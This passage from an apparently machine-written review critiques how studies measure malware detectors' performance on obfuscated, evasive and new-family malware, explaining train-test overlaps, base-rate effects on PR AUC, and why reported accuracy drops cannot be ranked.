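| 64-bit Windows | 814 | 1.3% | 0.999 | 0.465 | 0.950 |
| Android | 256 | 1.1% | 0.988 | 0.237 | 0.910 |

The PDF detector had the second-highest PR AUC on the challenge set but the lowest ROC AUC. Its PR AUC was high in large part because malware made up a large share of its test set. The very low PR AUC for Android may have little to do with the files themselves, because the detector trained on all formats scored 0.76 on the same test.

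#### Why the challenge set is not a paired split

The challenge files have no known originals, so a drop from the ordinary test to the challenge set compares two different collections of malware.

The dates don't run from originals to variants either. To make the set as large as possible, Joyce and colleagues took files from all 64 weeks of the collection, including the 52-week training period. If the files are spread evenly, about four-fifths of them date from that period, and the detector could have trained on malware newer than those files.

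Some challenge files may have close copies in the training set. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates of a challenge file only if they came from the same week. A copy that first appeared a week later could stay in training, with a label from a scan made months afterwards, when the engines were better able to detect it. A vendor facing the challenge file on its first day would not have had that copy or its label.

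These overlaps make the test easier, while selecting files that every engine missed makes it harder. The published results don't separate these two effects on the PR AUC of 0.57.

#### Families that are new to the detector

The test on new families used 75 that had at least ten files in the last 12 weeks and none in the training data. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their detector handles new versions of known families well but does clearly worse on new families.

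The evidence for the first part of this conclusion is fairly good. Malware from those 75 families makes up less than 1% of the ordinary test, so the score of 0.997 mostly reflects other malware. Much of that other malware consists of later members of known families, but the detector had usually trained on many earlier members of these families, not just one original.

The second part is less certain because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 0.9% of the test on new families, and that difference alone would lower PR AUC considerably. If 2,709 ordinary malicious files replaced the new families, fewer than half of the detector's alarms at a 1% false positive rate would be correct, and the PR AUC might be no higher than 0.90. A ROC AUC for the new families, or a test with equally few ordinary malicious files, would show whether the new families are harder to detect.

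The detector had a much higher PR AUC on the new families than on the challenge set, even though malware made up a smaller share of the new-family test data. Malware that had evaded every antivirus engine was therefore harder for it to detect than malware from families it had never trained on.

### Why the drops cannot be ranked

*LFreeDA* (2025), another Windows study, found a much smaller effect than the large drops above. The paper, which presents a method for adapting detectors to newer files without labels, trained detectors on unobfuscated malware and tested them on encrypted malware from the following month. Accuracy fell by about 1% to 3.5%, depending on the type of neural network. The next table compares this result with the others.

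| Study | Were the originals of the test files in training? | Other differences between the two scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and Leach | For at most three-quarters of the malware | Baseline undefined | Accuracy from 92.8% to 79.2% |
| Molina-Coronado and colleagues, own detector | No | Some apps have more obfuscated versions than others | Recall from 92.0% to 88.9% |
| *LFreeDA* | Test malware is from a later month | None reported | Accuracy down about 1% to 3.5% |
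| Vieira and colleagues, trained without ERMDS | Unknown | Different source and period | Recall at 1% false positives from 97.5% to 9.4% |
| Joyce and colleagues, challenge set | Unknown | Files selected because engines missed them, and much less malware in the test | PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.57 |

The last column can't be used to rank detectors, or to rank kinds of change by how much damage they do, if only because the results use different measures. Suppose a detector's recall falls from 95% to 75% and its false positive rate stays at 5%. That 20-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by 12 points if 60% of the test files are malware, but by only 2 points if 10% are. It lowers the average of recall and the share of benign files correctly passed by 10 points in both cases.

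The baseline scores also measure different things. Molina-Coronado and colleagues compared obfuscated apps with unmodified versions of the same apps, so their drop mostly reflects the transformation. Vieira and colleagues compared files from different datasets, so their much larger drop also includes differences in source and age. The studies also used different transformations, and the Android results show that even one kind of transformation can have very different effects depending on the tool.

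Testing several detectors on the same files removes most of these problems, but a ranking by lost accuracy can still mislead. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested detectors of malicious Python packages before and after obfuscation. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for the paper's own detector, which uses a language model to describe what the code does, and by 23 points for one that relies on conventional machine learning. It rose by 26 points for Bandit4Mal, a tool with hand-written rules. Bandit4Mal would therefore come first in a ranking by lost accuracy, even though it wrongly flagged 55% of harmless packages after obfuscation, up from 11% before.
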